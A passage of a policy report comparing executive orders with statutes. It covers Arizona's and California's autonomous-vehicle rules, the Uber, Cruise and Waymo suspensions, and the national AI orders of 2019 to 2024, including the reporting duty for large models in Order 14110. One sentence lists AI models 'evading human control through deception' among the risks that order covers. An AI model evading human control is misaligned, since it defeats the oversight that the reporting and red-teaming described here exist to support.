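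Arizona had no permit to revoke, so the order treated companies that complied as "licensed to operate the vehicle". As with Ohio's power to pause testing, a company could have challenged the statutory basis for this. Ducey suspended Uber's testing later that month, but Uber had already taken its cars off the road and had little reason to go to court.

In October 2018, Ducey set up the Institute for Automated Mobility, in which companies, universities and state officials work together. He wanted it to address questions such as who is liable after a crash. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Adams said the state had not been wrong to allow testing before it had the answers.

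### What the statute kept, dropped and added

The House passed HB 2813 by 59 votes to 0 and the Senate by 26 to 1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*, a summary for the legislature. The table compares the orders with the text Ducey signed, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2813* (2021).

| Subject | Orders of 2015 and 2018 | Statute of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
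| Federal standards | A driverless car must meet them | Kept, "when required by federal law" |
| System failure | The car must reach a safe state | Kept |
| Traffic law | The car must obey it, and police can cite the company | Kept; the automated system counts as the driver |
| Title, registration, insurance | Required | Kept |
| Written statement | Required before running without a person in the car | Kept; the company must also file a police interaction plan |
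| Police guidance | The state police write it | Kept; they must consult companies before revising it |
| Missing paperwork | Immediate cease-and-desist letter | Kept |
| Safety suspension | Possible for breaking any applicable law | Replaced by a fixed procedure |
| Safety drivers | Licensed, and authorised by the company | Licensed and able to take over |
| New state rules | The transport department may add them | Allowed if not "unreasonable or unduly burdensome" |
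| Cities and counties | No special limits | They may not tax or regulate autonomous vehicles |
| Equipment | Ordinary vehicle law applies | Cars that humans cannot drive need no mirrors, wipers or windshield |
| Committee | Created in 2015 | None |

Some of these additions required legislation because a governor cannot change the traffic code. Arizona's code required the driver in an injury crash to stop, give a name, show a licence on request and help the injured person, but a car with nobody in it cannot show a licence. Under the statute, the car must stop and stay at the scene, and the car or its owner must contact the police and provide the owner's details. The legislature also applied ordinary ride-hailing and trucking rules to driverless vehicles, except where a rule only makes sense for a human driver.

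The companies probably benefited most from the protection against local rules. A robotaxi company that serves several suburbs does not have to negotiate with each town or pay it a fee, although airports can still charge reasonable fees and decide where cars pick people up.

HB 2813 became law after the NTSB had named the transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing as a factor in the Tempe crash. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* recommends that Arizona require companies to apply to test and explain how they would manage safety risks, and that a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit. HB 2813 includes neither of these main reforms and codifies an order that Ducey had written before the crash.

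The Arizona Department of Transportation has kept one condition that legislators left out. On its form for testing with a safety driver, it still asks a company to affirm that only a trained employee, contractor or other authorised person will operate or monitor the car. The department promises to contact the company within 24 to 48 hours.

### Suspending a car under the statute

The statute makes its own procedure the only way for the transport department to suspend an autonomous vehicle's registration, or otherwise restrict the vehicle, for safety reasons. (Missing paperwork and commercial trucks have separate rules.) Suppose a software update makes a robotaxi run red lights. The department would have to take these steps:

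1. It needs evidence that the vehicle is probably in unsafe mechanical condition and likely to endanger people. It may then ask the company for information.
2. The company has a "reasonable time", which the department sets, to reply with documents, a meeting or a demonstration.
3. If the department still finds the vehicle unsafe, it may send a notice of intent to suspend. The notice must include its reasons and evidence, and a deadline for the company to certify that it has fixed the problem.
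4. If the company misses the deadline, or its certification is untrue, the department suspends the registration.

A company that disputes the finding has ten days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 60 days of the request. The company can then go to court.

None of these steps has a minimum length, so an official could set deadlines of a day and finish within a week. But the company gets two chances to respond before a suspension takes effect, even after a death. The department must lift a suspension when it receives the required certification, without first testing the car. A company might argue that bad software is not a "mechanical" fault, although the statute lists adjustments to the driving system among the possible fixes. The procedure refers to "an autonomous vehicle", so it is unclear whether one notice could cover a whole fleet.

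Arizona's general law lets agencies suspend a licence immediately in an emergency, but a company could argue that the word "exclusive" in the 2021 statute rules that out. A governor could still write to a company, as Ducey did to Uber, but the company would now have a statute to cite if it refused to stop. As written, the 2018 order let Arizona stop a company faster than the statute does.

Norman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane*, written for the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the limits as a strength because companies can predict what the department will do when it has only the powers that the statute grants. Norman adds that it can still step in and demand data when vehicles perform unsafely. Companies deciding where to deploy cars have good reason to want that certainty, but pedestrians might prefer an official who can act immediately.

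### Did the order build its own support?

In Foster's model, an order can strengthen the people who benefit from it until they can protect the policy themselves. Arizona looks like a good example. In 2015 the state had one or two active companies. By 2021 it had a driverless taxi service open to the public, and the legislature gave the industry almost everything in the orders, plus protections Ducey could not have granted alone.

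But the legislature was siding with companies like Uber before the industry arrived. In 2014 it passed a bill to legalise ride-hailing, which Ducey's Republican predecessor vetoed, and Ducey signed one the next year. The legislature also passed laws allowing truck platooning in 2017, delivery robots in 2018 and small cargo-carrying devices in 2019, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's timeline. It might well have passed a law on self-driving cars in 2015 if Ducey had asked for one.

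Uber also fits the model poorly. Ducey had courted it more openly than any other company, but it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and was not testing there when the bill passed. The orders never had to survive an unfriendly governor, because Ducey was still in office when he signed their replacement. The industry also had little opposition to overcome, since the bill drew only one vote against it in the two final votes. The orders probably did more to shape the statute's contents than to make it possible, because by 2021 legislators had a working text to copy and companies knew which changes they wanted.

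### The framework since 2021

In 2022, legislators extended the policy by creating a category for low-speed electric vehicles that carry neither a driver nor passengers. Because legislators had codified the policy, Katie Hobbs, the Democrat who succeeded Ducey in January 2023, could not undo it alone.

The basic requirements have not changed under Hobbs. In March 2026, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver* still listed the police interaction plan and the written statement as requirements, and a cease-and-desist letter as the consequence of filing neither. The plan must follow the police guidance of May 14, 2018, because the legislature wrote that date into the statute. By March 2025, 13 companies had obtained permission to test or operate, according to Norman.

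The oversight committee has become the Connected and Automated Vehicle Team, an informal group with no fixed membership. It usually holds monthly discussions but does not decide applications. In August 2025, state officials were due to meet Tesla privately about its application to run robotaxis with and without human drivers. Dan O'Dowd, a software executive who campaigns against Tesla's driving systems, wanted regulators to test the technology at least minimally first. The statute does not require a test. A company that wants to run driverless cars has to file the right documents, and the department can use its safety powers once it has evidence of a problem.

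Much of that evidence is likely to come from federal regulators, since Arizona requires little reporting. An analysis of NHTSA's crash reports by the Arizona Mirror, a news site, found 403 incidents involving automated driving systems in the state between 2021 and May 2025. Waymo accounted for 337 of them, and most of the incidents happened when a human driver hit a Waymo car. Norman also cites Waymo's own estimate that its rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag is 81% lower than the average human driver's. These numbers are encouraging for Waymo, but Arizona's light rules applied equally to Uber in 2018, and the state could not tell from its own records which company was safer.

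## Suspensions after incidents: Tempe in 2018 and California in 2023 and 2026

Governor Ducey of Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests 8 days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. California's DMV suspended the robotaxi company Cruise 22 days after an incident in 2023, and barred Waymo from freeways 6 days after one in 2026. These cases give little support to one of the main arguments for executive orders, that they allow a fast response to incidents. Ducey used a letter rather than an executive order, and Uber had already taken its cars off the road.

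| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | March 18: a test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe | October 2: a driverless car drags an injured pedestrian in San Francisco | November 5: three driverless cars enter a closed construction zone near Burlingame |
| Company's own halt | Immediately, in four cities | None before the official stop | None before the official stop |
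| Official stop | March 26 | October 24 | November 11 |
| Suspension time | 8 days | 22 days | 6 days |
| Instrument | Governor's letter | DMV order | DMV restriction on permits |
| Legal basis | The governor's stated expectations of companies | State vehicle code and a DMV rule | DMV rule of April 2026 |
| Scope | All Uber's self-driving tests in the state | Driverless cars, but not tests with a safety driver | Driverless cars on freeways |
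| Conditions for return | None published | Correct the faults to the DMV's satisfaction | Show that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards |
| Outcome | Uber closed its Arizona programme in May 2018 | Cruise never regained its driverless permits | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. She was the first person in the United States to die in a crash with a self-driving vehicle. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel.

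NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver to take over.

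The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving.

### The governor's letter

Uber immediately stopped its self-driving tests in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. On March 21 the Tempe police released a 22-second video of the crash. Five days later Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the footage raised concerns about the company's ability to test safely in Arizona, according to AZPM's *Gov. Ducey Suspends Uber From Autonomous Testing* (2018). He also directed the state transport department to suspend Uber's testing. The suspension was indefinite and applied only to Uber.

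Ducey did not need an executive order to suspend Uber's testing, because he did not want to change the policy that other companies relied on. Order 2018-04 stayed in force unchanged.

Governor Ducey needed some legal authority to suspend Uber's testing, but his letter was vague about its source. In the passages quoted by AZPM and Transport Topics' *Arizona Suspends Uber’s Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, he cites no statute, rule or section of an order. He writes that his "expectation" is that companies put public safety first, and that the crash was "an unquestionable failure to comply with this expectation". Failing to meet a governor's expectation does not necessarily break the law.

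The governor could instruct the transport department, which he supervised. It is less clear what the department could do to Uber. Order 2018-04 let the state withdraw permission from a company that broke the law, but on March 26 nobody had established that Uber had done so, and three investigations were under way. Uber needed no paperwork or licence to test with a safety driver, so neither the order's cease-and-desist letter nor Arizona's emergency suspension law fitted its case.

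Uber did not contest the letter, so no court examined any of this. The letter mainly affected Uber's return. Ducey's spokesman, Daniel Scarpinato, said that Uber would remain barred in Arizona even if it resumed testing elsewhere. Uber closed its Arizona programme in May 2018 and returned to public roads that December in another state, with two people in each car.

Massachusetts acted even less formally. In the week after the crash, it quietly asked the companies testing there to keep their cars off the road for a few days, even though none of them had been involved in it. Most companies kept driving in other states.

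California already required companies to report every accident and to count each year how often human drivers took over. Scarpinato would not say whether the governor regretted having no such rule. A similar rule might have revealed the problems with Uber's cars, including trouble in construction zones, before The New York Times reported them.

### What the NTSB found

The NTSB investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. It adopted its report on the Tempe crash on November 19, 2019, twenty months after Herzberg's death.

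The board determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. The board also blamed Uber for conditions that made such distraction likely. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, which the board calls automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked footage from cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road.

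The board also attributed the crash partly to Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment, and to the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. It criticised the state for not having created a process for reviewing test programmes since the crash.

Ducey's spokesman said the state appreciated the board's work and would review the recommendations, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*. The 2021 statute included neither the applications nor the expert reviews that the board wanted. The board had more success with the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which it asked to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to review applications. The board closed that recommendation in December 2020, though telling states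 about application reviews is much easier than getting states to adopt them.

Board member Jennifer Homendy said that both the federal government and Arizona had failed to regulate the tests, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. The board recommended that NHTSA evaluate companies' voluntary safety self-assessments and make them mandatory, which NHTSA still has not done.

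It is uncertain whether a permit requirement would have saved Herzberg. Uber was also testing in San Francisco under California's permit rules, and still ran its programme badly. An expert review of the kind the board described would have been more demanding than those rules, and would have required Uber to explain why one person could safely do a job that two had done before. The governor sent his letter after Herzberg's death, so sending it sooner after the crash could not have helped her.

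### Cruise: 22 days and a disputed video

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already in trouble with California's regulators before its most serious crash. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, allowed it to expand its commercial robotaxi service to 24 hours a day. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck.

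At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. This was quick but depended on Cruise's agreement.

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk in San Francisco and fled. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour before stopping again.

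The next day Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol and showed them video from the car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the footage ended at the first stop and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video, and received it on October 13.

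Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. Lawyers the company hired to review the episode reported in January 2024 that its staff had intended to play the whole recording, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. They also found that Cruise's staff had not told the officials about the dragging. The two accounts differ on what Cruise intended, but both support the DMV's main complaint that the company did not tell it about the dragging.

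On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, effective immediately. In its order on driverless testing, the DMV reasoned that the car's second movement suggested Cruise vehicles might not respond safely when a person was hurt, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the DMV to judge the risk in time. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime, and police could impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

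Cruise was responsible for only part of the 22 days. The DMV knew about the dragging by October 13 at the latest, and Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for another 11 days. The DMV's own rule allowed immediate suspension when public safety required it, so it already had enough to justify a temporary stop, even if officials needed more time to study the recording and prepare an order that would survive a challenge.

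Two days after the suspension, Cruise also paused its driverless cars in other states. It never regained permission to run them in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in 2024. Although a suspension is legally temporary, one with no end date can put a company out of business if it loses money every month its cars are off the road.

### California's suspension rule

Under the old rule, the DMV normally had to give a company 15 days' written notice before suspending a testing permit, but it had to act immediately if safety required it, according to California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*. The updated regulations, which took effect in stages from April 28, 2026, added a choice between doing nothing and taking away the whole permit. The procedure for urgent cases is in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous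 Vehicles*, the rule for commercial services:

1. The DMV determines that a company's vehicles pose an "imminent hazard".
2. It can suspend or revoke the permit immediately, or restrict it. It may, for example, reduce the fleet, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the hours, or require a person in the car.
3. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.
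4. The company submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV lifts the restriction when it is satisfied.

The DMV must give 30 days' notice before a suspension unless there is an urgent hazard or another listed ground for immediate action. In California, unlike in Arizona, the company makes its case after the cars have stopped.

This puts a lot of trust in the DMV. Its director, or an employee the director chooses, runs the hearing, so the department reviews its own decision. A company can lose far more from three weeks of restricted commercial service than the DMV loses from a wrong decision. But the hearing deadline keeps a company from waiting indefinitely for a chance to respond, and a company that loses can still go to court.

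The new rule also lets the DMV demand information about an incident, and set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. The DMV can act on a credible account from the public or a post on a public website, without waiting for a crash report. If the rule had existed in October 2023, the DMV could have given Cruise a day or two to hand over the full recording.

The DMV took years to write the rule, publishing the first draft on August 30, 2024, and adopting the final version 606 days later. It only had to write the rule once and can use it in days after each future incident, but a fair comparison with a governor's letter should also count the time it took to write.

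### Waymo: a ban on one kind of road

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported that the company began returning to freeways in late July.

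On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways for commercial service and testing.

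Nobody was hurt in either incident, yet the DMV acted much faster than it had after a Cruise car dragged an injured person. This time it could take a milder measure. Under the old rules, it would have had to stop all of Waymo's passenger trips in California, which exceeded a million a month by September 2025, or rely on the company's goodwill. The DMV also had earlier incidents to consider. Its spokesman told KQED that the danger came from "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

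The public did not learn of the ban until November 17, a delay of six days. The delay mattered less because the company was already obeying the ban, but passengers and road workers had a reasonable interest in knowing sooner. Ducey's letter, by contrast, became public the day he sent it.

Counting from the incidents of May 18, the DMV took 177 days to impose the ban, rather than 6. The right starting date depends on what the ban was for. Three cars in one closed lane might not have justified it alone, and the DMV relied on a pattern that had started in the spring. However, Waymo paused freeway rides for about two months during that time, so its cars were not endangering road crews for the whole 177 days.

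Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. These figures average over all kinds of roads, so a rare danger to construction crews would barely affect them. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, that Waymo also changes its software constantly, so its past record is an imperfect guide to how its current cars perform. Waymo can be safer than human drivers overall and still need to stay off freeways until it fixes this fault.

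The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of November 18, the DMV had given no timeline.

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Arizona officials had issued no suspension, yet California's decision gave Phoenix much the same protection. Waymo probably paused there because its cars run similar software everywhere and it didn't want the same failure filmed in another state while it was trying to satisfy California's regulator. But the pause in Phoenix is voluntary, so Waymo can end it without satisfying anyone in Arizona.

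### Federal recalls and crash reports

Federal regulators have had a smaller part in these suspensions. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update and may not take any cars off the road. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the construction-zone problem in June 2026, and less than five months later its cars again entered a closed construction zone. In an earlier case, NHTSA accepted a software fix for three Pony.ai cars after one hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California in October 2021. The DMV had withdrawn the company's permit before NHTSA accepted the fix.

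California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads in October 2023. NHTSA's investigation of the cars for braking too hard ended ten months later, in August 2024, after a recall.

Under California's rule, though, the DMV can immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. The suspension covers only those vehicles, and the company can get it lifted by completing the recall.

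Crash reports are more useful to state officials because they arrive sooner. In the year to June 2026, AV companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA. The reports' usefulness depends on what companies include, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. California now requires companies to send it the same reports, and will keep requiring them even if NHTSA cancels its order.

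But companies have to report only crashes. None of Waymo's cars hit anything on November 5, so a regulator relying only on crash reports would not have known about the incident. Police, road crews and people with phones may notice this kind of failure first, which is a good reason to let the DMV question companies based on a public post.

### Do orders respond faster?

With so few cases, one debatable starting date can remove nearly the whole difference between Arizona's and California's suspension times. California's two cases average 14 days against Arizona's 8, which makes the governor seem faster. If the Cruise case is counted from October 13, when the DMV received the full video, it took 11 days and California's average falls to 8.5.

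None of the three stops was an executive order, either. Ducey's letter comes closest, since it came from a governor and had no clear statutory basis. It shows that a governor can respond within about a week, but the Waymo case shows that an agency can too, and a governor of a state with a permit system can also write such a letter.

How long the risky cars kept driving after the incident matters more to people on the road. The governor's letter did not shorten that time, because Uber had stopped at once. Cruise's driverless cars ran for another 22 days in California and Waymo's kept using freeways for 6 days. In both cases, the DMV's decision took cars off the road that the company had been willing to keep there.

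Companies stop voluntarily when continuing would harm them more than pausing. That decision is easy after a death, and Uber stopped without waiting for the state. Cruise did not stop after a crash that it had described incompletely, and Waymo kept driving on freeways in November after an incident with no injuries. Government power therefore matters most in less obvious cases, where the company thinks it can keep operating.

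A list of suspensions also leaves out every incident after which officials did nothing. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority complained to the Public Utilities Commission that robotaxis were blocking traffic, sometimes for hours, and asked it not to let Waymo expand across the city. By the Assembly committee's count, the DMV had taken formal action against only two AV companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, by June 2026. A state that rarely acts could still have a short average time from incident to suspension, because the average covers only the cases in which it acted.

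Three cases can show what is possible, but they are too few to show what is typical. They also differ in ways unrelated to the legal instrument. The facts in Tempe were available within days, partly because the police released a video, whereas the DMV learned the key fact about Cruise late. Waymo had a record of similar incidents. A researcher would need dozens of comparable incidents, including those that officials ignored, to separate the effect of the instrument from that of the evidence.

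None of the three companies defied an official order to stop, so the cases also can't show whether a governor's letter would be as enforceable as a permit suspension against a company that did.

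## National AI orders from 2019 to January 2025: what was carried out and what survived

President Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term, and President Biden kept both throughout his own. Biden's main AI order lasted 448 days before Trump revoked it. A change of party evidently doesn't determine whether an AI order survives. Trump's early orders dealt with research budgets and the government's own use of AI, which Democrats had little reason to oppose. Biden's order also required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, and Republicans had promised to repeal the order.

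### Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020

Trump signed Order 13859 on February 11, 2019. The order imposed no duties on private companies (White House, *Executive Order 13859*, 2019). Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority and budget an "appropriate" amount for it, so an agency could comply without spending more. They also had to look for federal data they could open to researchers and give AI projects more time on government supercomputers.

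The two most important tasks were each due in 180 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, published its plan for AI technical standards on time. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its final memo advising agencies on regulating AI in the private sector on November 17, 2020, 465 days late. Regulators then had another 180 days to write their own plans, so those plans were due in May 2021, four months into Biden's term.

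Trump's *Executive Order 13960*, of December 3, 2020, set nine principles for federal agencies' own use of AI, including that it be accurate, secure and regularly monitored. Each agency had to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, leaving out classified and sensitive ones, and then fix or retire any use that broke the principles. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt.

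Trump left office 48 days later. Only the minor deadlines at 30 and 45 days, such as naming a responsible official in each agency, fell within his term. Biden's officials did all the work on the inventories, which Biden could have cancelled by revoking the order. He was revoking many of Trump's other orders at the time, so leaving these two in place suggests at least that nobody in the new White House objected to them.

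According to Brookings, Biden's own approach to AI began with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The blueprint was not binding, and for the first 1,013 days of Biden's presidency the main executive orders on AI were Trump's.

### What Congress put into statute

Congress codified much of Order 13859 in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it attached to the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021 (Inside Global Tech, 2021), 690 days after Trump signed the order. The White House then published a list of the provisions in the act that had started as his policy.

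The Advancing American AI Act did something similar for Order 13960. It became law on December 23, 2022, 750 days after the order, and was again part of a defence bill. This time Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House.

| Subject | In the order | In the statute |
|---|---|---|
| National AI initiative (13859) | Agencies coordinate research, data, standards, training and work with allies | Codified; the president must run it until January 1, 2031 |
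| Data and computing (13859) | Agencies open up data and prioritise computing time | Codified, with a plan for a shared national research resource |
| Technical standards (13859) | NIST writes a plan | Expanded to include a framework for assessing AI risks |
| Regulation of companies' AI (13859) | OMB advises regulators | Absent from the White House's list |
| Inventories of government AI (13960) | Every agency, every year | Codified for five years |
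| Principles for government AI (13960) | Agencies must follow them | OMB must consider them when it writes guidance |
| Fixing or retiring uses that break the principles (13960) | Required | No equivalent |

Congress enacted the inexpensive, uncontroversial parts and weakened or left out those that might have constrained someone. Codifying the nine principles would have bound every agency to them, but the law only requires OMB to "consider" them along with the views of several other bodies, according to the text CustomsMobile reproduces from the notes to the US Code.

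The codified provisions also have expiry dates. Under the U.S. Code, the national AI initiative ends ten years after January 1, 2021. The statutory duty to keep inventories expires in early 2028, while the yearly duty in Order 13960 has no end date. If no president revokes the order and Congress does not renew the statute, only the order will still require inventories in 2029. That would surprise anyone who thinks of statutes as the permanent option, though a president could still quickly end the order's requirement.

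For supporters of Order 13859, the practical gain was that a new president could not simply cancel the initiative. Biden did not want to cancel it, so nobody has tested that protection.

### Stanford's search for evidence

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University checked whether agencies had carried out Orders 13859 and 13960 and the AI in Government Act, according to *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The act, which became law on December 27, 2020, required OMB to write a memo on agencies' use of AI and required the government's personnel office to define the skills that AI jobs need.

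The researchers broke the three documents into 45 requirements and searched public records for evidence that the responsible agency had met each one. They also searched more than 200 agencies for the plans identifying each regulator's powers over AI and for the inventories of AI uses.

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published that December, found that fewer than 40% of the requirements could be verified as carried out. About 88% of the agencies examined had not published a plan on their regulatory powers, and roughly half had not published an inventory, including some that were clearly using machine learning.

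An agency may have met a requirement without telling anyone, so an unverified requirement is not necessarily unmet. This objection has some force for tasks such as giving AI researchers priority on a supercomputer, but very little for the plans and inventories, which were meant to be published.

Statutes did no better than orders in this study, and one case was worse than any under the orders. The AI in Government Act gave OMB 270 days, until September 23, 2021, to issue its memo. OMB issued it on March 28, 2024, 917 days late. The personnel office's work on job skills was due in June 2022, but it published its list of AI skills in July 2023. These deadlines applied no matter who was president, and officials under Biden missed them just as officials under Trump had missed those in Order 13859.

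Agencies faced no obvious penalty for missing these deadlines. Each of Trump's orders ends with a standard clause that bars anyone from enforcing the order in court. People can sometimes sue an agency that ignores a statutory deadline, but they have to show that the delay harmed them, and hardly anyone could show harm from the lack of a memo on how the government uses its own software. Statutory requirements did draw attention from Congress, which held hearings after the Stanford paper came out and asked agencies for regular updates, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024).

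OMB wrote its memo because a president set another deadline. Biden's Order 14110 gave it 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and OMB published the memo on day 150. An order backed by the president's attention produced in five months what a statute had not produced in more than three years, although OMB had presumably done some of the thinking by then.

### Drafting Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and most of it took effect at once. Drafting it took at least four months.

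In June 2023, Biden discussed AI with Barack Obama by phone and then over lunch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*, and senior advisers built the framework over the summer. The White House was also collecting voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies. On the day of the signing, an official told reporters that Biden had instructed his team "several months ago", MeriTalk reported.

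Accounts differ on how quickly Biden wanted the AI order written. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled that Biden wanted staff to move with urgency, according to Fortune (2023). Good Morning America's *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* reports that another official told ABC that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed. Both may be true if Biden wanted a long document quickly. Four or five months is slow for an executive order, but far less than the 690 days Congress took to codify the first AI order.

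The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counts 150 requirements in it. These covered areas including biological weapons, visas for AI researchers, discrimination, copyright and transport, and most had deadlines between 90 days and a year. Thrower's findings imply that the order's length and prominence both put it at greater risk of revocation.

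### The duty to report large models

Nearly all of the 150 requirements applied to government agencies. The important exception was section 4.2, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies.

The duty covered what the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls a dual-use foundation model, a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order lists three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition applied even to models with safeguards, so a company could not escape the duty by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

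A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government about:

- its training runs, and how it protected them from theft and tampering;
- who held the finished model's parameters, and how it secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do dangerous things, and what it had done about the problems they found.

A definition based on danger is hard to apply before a model is built, so Biden set a provisional threshold that companies could calculate. They had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications). No publicly known model had used that many when he signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

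Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs get perhaps a third of the theoretical speed, so five weeks is more realistic. The same cluster could cross the biological threshold in under an hour.

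Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. Biden assigned the Commerce Department to replace the computing threshold with a better definition and keep it updated. An agency can update a definition more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

Commerce began with a survey that required companies to report each time they trained a new large language model and to share the safety results. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it publicly on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The White House marked the task as finished, but Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker still listed it as "in progress" that June, because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and companies, lobbyists and members of Congress were pushing back.

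A survey is a weak basis for a permanent duty, so on September 11, 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The next inauguration was 131 days away. Even the small trucking changes described earlier took 418 days from proposal to effect, so a contested rule on AI developers was unlikely from the start to take effect before then.

A second proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models on the companies' computers. It was also still unfinished a year later.

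The sequence of deadlines in the order contributed to this. On critical infrastructure, for instance, agencies had 90 days to assess the risks and 180 days to put NIST's voluntary framework into their safety guidelines. They then had another 240 days to start making the guidelines mandatory, a deadline that fell in late December 2024, about four weeks before Biden left office. Putting voluntary guidance first is sensible if officials want to learn before they regulate, but it meant that the binding parts were the least finished when the administration changed.

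### How many tasks agencies finished on time

The White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had met every 90-day deadline (Government Executive, *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says*, 2024), and it made the same claim at six months (Axios, 2024). Stanford researchers checked these claims using the method they had applied to Trump's orders.

| | Day 90 (January 28, 2024) | Day 180 (April 27, 2024) |
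|---|---|---|
| Due and claimed as finished by the White House | 21 | 69 |
| Confirmed as finished by Stanford | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |
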